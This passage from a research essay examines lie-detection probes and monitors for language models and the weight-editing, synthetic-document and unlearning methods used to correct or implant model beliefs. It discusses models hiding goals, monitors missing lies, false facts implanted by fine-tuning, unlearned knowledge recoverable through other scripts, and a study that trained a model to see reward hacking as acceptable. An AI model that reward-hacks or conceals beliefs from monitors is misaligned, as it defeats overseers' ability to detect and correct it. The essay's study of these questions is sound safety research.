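This repair addresses whether the sign stays the same across contexts. It doesn't help separate the model's view from the role's, because the coordinates measure what kind of character is speaking. A flat-earther who sincerely explains that the horizon looks flat would probably have coordinates close to the whistleblowers'. The method is useful for detecting a dishonest role, but it can't show that an honest one is mistaken.

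Fitting a separate probe for each context avoids the problem of transfer, but it requires labelled statements from that context, which are hardest to get where the model is hiding something. Separate probes may still not be enough, since Cooney and colleagues fitted a new detector to each model trained to lie and still saw the drop.

A role might also affect only the later layers, after the network has worked out the facts. In the quirky models, probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer whose AUROC is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, that is the first layer to reach 0.88. But the depth at which a role takes effect varies. In one study, persona effects appeared only after the halfway point. Gemma's chakra readings inverted about a third of the way through, as soon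 as a probe could read factuality at all reliably, so there was no earlier layer to use instead.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows, instead of relying on an outside reader. This persona can use the network's own computations, but its reports raise the same doubt about whose view they express. Researchers would need to check the reports against tasks where performance depends on that knowledge.

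### False alarms and misses

If a monitor raises an alarm when a model asserts something that the monitor's truth reading marks as false, the monitor's errors depend on what that reading tracks.

| The reading follows | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own view, whatever the role | Fiction and open role play | Errors that the network shares |
| The current character's view | Few in role play | Falsehoods that the character sincerely accepts |
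| The reply that the situation calls for | Honest replies that defy the user's expectations | Lies that the prompt invites |

The first row fits a network with one store of facts and a persona that filters the output. A monitor would catch most lies, but someone would have to decide which false statements are harmless performances. The second row fits a network in which context selects what counts as true. The monitor would seem to work well because it would raise few alarms during role play. But it would also raise no alarm when a model's own earlier output had led it into a delusion that it then passed on to a user. Tests on the default assistant can't distinguish the two rows, because all three nearly always agree there.

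When lies are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it measures the right thing. Suppose that one reply in a thousand is a lie, and that a monitor catches 73% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies, like the corrected Apollo probe. Out of 100,000 replies, it would catch 73 of the 100 lies and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem for cyberattacks by passing uncertain cases to a language model, which then has to read fewer than 10% of prompts. This language model can detect an attack by reading the request, but to detect a lie it needs information about either the truth or what the monitored model believes. It can sometimes find that belief in the monitored model's written reasoning, but it would miss a lie if the reasoning didn't include why the model was lying.

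Cooney and colleagues therefore distinguish two hoped-for uses of lie detectors. The first is as one of several tools in an audit, which requires only a moderate signal. The "did you lie?" probe may already provide that. The second is to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with 95% confidence. This would require all four premises to hold in the contexts where a model has the most reason to hide the goal.

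## What correcting a model's beliefs requires

A lasting correction to a model's beliefs has to change its weights. For example, a chatbot trained before a company appointed a new chief executive keeps naming the old one. A system prompt or a steering vector would help only while it was present, and steering had the opposite effect on some of Gemma's answers after the long conversation about chakras.

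### Three ways to change the weights

*Weight editing* changes a few chosen weights by a formula. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, analyse three such methods, called ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. All three treat part of a multi-layer perceptron as a lookup table. When the network reads the company's name, the perceptron's first half produces a vector k, the key. Its second half multiplies k by a table of weights W, and the result, Wk, carries facts about the company. The editor finds a vector v* that would make the network output the new name, and computes the missing part, r = v* − Wk. In ROME, the change to the weights is

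ΔW = r(kᵀC⁻¹) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, so that the edit disturbs them as little as possible. Multiplying ΔW by k gives exactly r, so the edited table returns v* for this key. The method assumes that the fact can be changed at one place in the network, and that every question about the company produces roughly the same key there. Verma and colleagues point out that the layer where an editor writes need not be where the network stores the fact.

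*Synthetic document fine-tuning* lets training determine where in the network the change is made. Slocum and colleagues start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim they want the target model to believe is true. A language model proposes kinds of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, then writes and revises about 40,000 documents of these kinds. The researchers fine-tune the target model on them, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The assumption is that if a claim appears in enough different settings, training will connect it to whatever the network uses in all of them.

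*Unlearning* is meant to remove a fact from a model. Developers collect questions whose answers the model should lose and others whose answers it should keep. They then train the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, or to favor "I don't know" over them, while preserving the other answers. The assumption is that suppressing the unwanted answers also removes the knowledge behind them.

### What a successful correction does

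Whichever method they use, developers who test a correction in one setting and rely on it everywhere accept four premises:

- The change reaches every format and language.
- It carries over to whatever follows from the corrected fact.
- It holds under every persona.
- It leaves unrelated facts alone.

In 2021, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* defined measurements for most of the items on this list. Updating a model to treat "a viper is a vertebrate" as true should also make it treat a rewording of that sentence, and "a viper has a brain", as true. Its answers on whether vipers are venomous and whether Chile is a country should not change. Hase and colleagues did not test other languages or personas.

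They corrected wrong answers in models of about 100 million parameters, using ordinary training steps as one of their methods. The table gives that method's results on questions about people, such as where someone studied or which awards they won.

| Test | After one correction | After ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| New answer to the corrected question | 98% | 57% |
| Same new answer when reworded | 69% | 54% |
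| Unchanged answer to another question about the same person | 41% | 6% |
| Unchanged answers to other questions | 59% | 26% |

Many of the disturbed answers in the last two rows were already wrong and simply changed to different wrong answers, so overall accuracy on other questions fell by only two to four points. On a separate set of statements like those about vipers, 72% of the conclusions that should have followed did follow after one correction, and 61% after ten.

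### Corrections that don't reach their consequences

Larger models still have this problem. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models repeated the new fact 97% to 100% of the time. But when asked to name the head of state of that person's country without reasoning in writing, they were right only 30% of the time. Using their original knowledge, they had answered 51% to 54% of such questions correctly. Many of their wrong answers were the new fact itself, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

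The old fact had survived inside the network. When Qwen2.5 7B processes "the country she is a citizen of", its middle layers normally form something like their representation of that country, and later steps use it to find the head of state. After fine-tuning, this representation was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23%. When Shi replaced it with the representation of the new country, accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from under 30% to about 54%. The model could evidently do the second step, but fine-tuning had mostly taught it a new reply rather than changing the representation that the second step uses.

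Shi then trained the models to form the right representation as well as the right words, which raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%. This method also did less damage to other knowledge. After ordinary fine-tuning on a changed fact, Qwen2.5 correctly answered only 42% of the questions it had previously got right about the same relation for other people, and 83% of unrelated ones. With Shi's method, it correctly answered 66% and 92%.

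Weight editing has had similar trouble in older models. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL, after ROME edits, correctly answered 61.5% of direct questions but 12.5% of those that needed another step of reasoning. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Writing the same fact into several layers nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, adding 15.5 points. A fact may therefore have to be present at more than one depth before the network can use it.

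It may be better to correct the belief behind an error than the error itself. In *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025) had 7-billion-parameter models generate the belief that led to each wrong answer, such as "swallows are fish". They then trained the models to suppress that belief and favour a true one, which raised accuracy on new questions by up to 9.6 points. In one test, suppressing only the wrong answers lowered OLMo's accuracy on new questions from 42.9% to 39.6%. The generated beliefs may not be the ones the models used, but the gains suggest that one belief can support many answers.

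### Corrections that stay in one language

Verma and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit facts in English in Llama 3.1 8B. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. Even these lower figures may overstate how well the edits transferred, because a model that had never learned the original answer in Hindi would prefer the new one about half the time by chance.

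The formula for ΔW helps to explain the pattern. Suppose a Hindi question produces the key k₂ instead of k. The edit then adds αr, where

α = (kᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If we leave out C for simplicity and k is (1, 0), a German key of (0.4, 0.9) receives 40% of the change and a Hindi key of (0.05, 1) receives 5%. In Llama, Verma and colleagues measured an α of about 0.4 for German at its best layer, and below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu at every layer. They also found a larger obstacle. The change that would produce the right answer in Hindi mostly points in a different direction from r, so even applying r in full would not produce that answer.

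In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) edited 1,010 facts, most of them about Chinese culture and history. When they used MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, edits made in Chinese scored 63% in Chinese and 20% in English, while edits made in English scored 75% in English and 44% in Chinese. The 44% probably doesn't show partial transfer, because another editing method scored about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English whichever language it edited, which suggests that the model gets these scores when an edit has no effect. Hu and colleagues also gave the same fact one new value in Chinese and a different one in English, and the model produced each value in its own language. The earlier test with a bilingual person was meant to reveal this kind of double record, although here the editing may have created it.

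### Facts implanted with documents

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using prompting, AlphaEdit and training on synthetic documents. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest, and repeating each edit in many wordings didn't reliably help. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it was designed for changes such as "Paris" to "Rome" and here had to implant a whole story split into single sentences.

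Document training, like the persuasive prompts described earlier, led the model to use the false fact in tasks such as writing code and estimating budgets, but the belief held up much better under challenge. When the researchers told both models that they had just been trained on something false and asked them to answer from common sense, the prompted model largely gave up the claim, while the document-trained model hardly changed. In debates with a second model, the document-trained model often argued back, citing details from the invented world. Longer reasoning also made little difference. When Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens, it switched sides partway through at most 10% of the time.

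Plausibility, measured as the probability the untrained model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question, predicted most of the variation in how well a fact took hold (r² near 0.6 on most tests). The worst results came from claims such as "gravity follows an inverse cube law". A model trained on this claim used the inverse cube when solving physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text that stated the claim, it correctly identified the claim as the error.

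Such beliefs probably stay brittle because the training leaves related beliefs in place. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, planets could not keep stable orbits, which conflicts with much of what the model has already learned about orbits, tides and the length of the year. Any question that brings up this knowledge gives the model grounds to reject the claim. A false report that a golfer turned down a contract conflicts with much less. Probes support this explanation. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate true from false across many subjects, including the implanted ones. The probes still classified most of the false facts as false, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Some of the probes' successes may come from the style of the implanted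 facts' training documents, which used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

This is fairly good evidence that a model uses much of the same information across contexts. The documents were all in English, yet the model gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and it relied on the false claims in code and budgets that looked very unlike the documents. If it kept a separate record for each format, as Howe and Wingate's compartmentalized networks do, training in English should not have changed its answers in Korean. Weight edits that fail to carry over to other languages therefore don't prove that facts are stored separately, because another kind of training can carry over. But 40,000 documents about one claim is far more than a model sees for most facts, and the gravity example shows that an old belief can survive beside the new one.

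Document training also has side effects. Without precautions, a model trained to believe that a drug for the disease ALS had excellent trial results brought up the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a prefix greatly reduced this. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that training Qwen3-8B on documents about a single false fact made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". The average probability the model gave to "real" for real things, minus the average for invented ones, fell after training.

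Their main experiment shows that a model can be trained to accept a claim in one context only. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a prompt that stated the fact in a marked field. Given a new false fact in that field, the model treated it as true in 86% of its answers to simple questions, without mentioning the prompt, compared with 9% before training. In the model's middle layers, words such as "false" and "wrong" were no more prominent than when it recalled true facts, but they were more prominent when the same claim appeared elsewhere in the prompt. A model's behaviour and a reading of its internals can therefore both indicate that it accepts a claim, and both can depend on how the prompt is laid out.

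A belief can also pass most tests of depth and still fail to guide what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 56,000 documents that described *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score, as acceptable and useful to developers. The model then defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. They then trained it on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Telling other copies during this training that cheating was acceptable had kept them from becoming broadly misaligned, so the implanted belief should have done the same. Instead, the models trained on the documents were more misaligned, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models given neither the documents nor the instruction.

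When Jose and Stastny used documents to create a new link, between reward hacking and certain ethical views, the effects of later training did follow it. They conclude that documents can add new associations more easily than override existing ones, which fits the gravity result. However, whether cheating is acceptable is partly a question of values, so their finding may not apply to a factual correction, such as one about a chief executive.

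### What unlearning leaves behind

Facts that a model has unlearned in one format often remain available in others. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, trained models on invented facts, removed them almost completely in one language, and checked 173 other combinations of language and script. Two of their three methods achieved 90% removal in only 18% and 30% of these combinations. The third did so in 71%, but on average it made the answers worse than those of a model that had never learned the facts, so some of the apparent removal may be general damage. Removal also varied with script and wording within a single language. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that passed a standard test of forgetting in several languages but failed it when the script changed.

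A model may still hold knowledge after it stops giving the answers that unlearning targeted. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after unlearning. They had barely changed in the early and middle layers, where languages share most, and differed mostly in the later layers, which turn a result into words. The paper concludes that unlearning suppresses facts more than it erases them, and shows that much of the knowledge meant to be removed was still in the weights.

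*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tested six methods of making a model forget knowledge in one language. All six also weakened the same knowledge in other languages, even when the aim was to confine the forgetting to one. The languages therefore share some of their knowledge but not all of it, so a developer can't remove a fact from just one language or rely on that removal to clear it from the rest.

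### Twenty contexts

Suppose a correction has a 0.95 probability of working in each of 20 contexts. If the model stores the belief separately for each context, and the corrections succeed or fail independently, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If every context uses the same stored belief, the correction works in all of them or none, so the probability is 0.95. A developer who tested only one context would probably see the correction work in either case, and couldn't tell which case applied.

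The chance for a real model lies between these figures. A model may store a fact once for several languages that share a script and separately for others. If the 20 contexts fell into five families, each with its own record, the chance of correcting the fact in all 20 would be 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Even with a shared store, the model can fail to retrieve the corrected fact in some contexts. Failures can also be correlated without a shared store, because an implausible claim is harder to implant in any context.

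For an audit, the number of families matters more than the number of questions. Twenty English questions to the default assistant may all test one family. Even if the model answers them all correctly, there is still a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that the correction has failed in at least one of the other four families, and a hundred more English questions wouldn't reduce that chance. Asking one question in each family would be a better test, ideally repeating each a few times because answers vary.

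Nobody knows the families in advance, so auditors also need to sample widely. If a correction fails in 5% of contexts, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including a failure, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59. Even if the correction holds in all 20, the failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. These figures assume random sampling, but if a model has a reason to hide something, the correction may fail in exactly the contexts that auditors don't think of. They should therefore deliberately include distant contexts, such as another script, a question that needs two steps, a different persona and a plain document with no assistant in it.

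### The store or the assistant's replies

The premise about personas has the least evidence. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that trained beliefs survived in all 30 tests with either no system prompt or an ordinary assistant prompt, but both conditions are close to the default assistant. Changes do not always carry over between personas. Sturgeon and colleagues changed how a model spoke in character with little effect on what it marked as true, and Qwen3-32B made some trained errors when addressed as Qwen but not as Claude.

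Slocum and colleagues ran the most informative comparison. They trained a model on documents that each carried a notice saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The model came to believe the plausible claims anyway. They then trained it on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the model didn't believe the claims. They suggest that this training had changed a role-playing part of the network and left its ordinary answers alone. So training can teach a model to assert a claim fluently in one role without changing what it relies on outside that role.

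A correction made through the assistant's replies could have the same limit. To test this, developers could teach a model about the new chief executive using only English conversations with the assistant. They would then remove the chat format and give the model a Portuguese news article to continue. The article would be dated after the appointment, name neither executive, and break off partway through a sentence about where the company's chief executive went to university. If training had changed only the assistant's replies, the model would tend to give the old executive's university. If it had changed stored information that the model also uses in other contexts, the model would give the new executive's university.

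A wrong university wouldn't by itself show that the correction failed, because models often fail at two-step questions. The developers should first check that the model can complete such articles about other companies and that it knows where both executives studied. They should also run the test on a model trained to pretend, which ought to fail, and on one trained with documents, which ought to pass. If the corrected model gives neither university, Shi's measurement can show which of the two people its middle layers represent when it processes the words "the company's chief executive".
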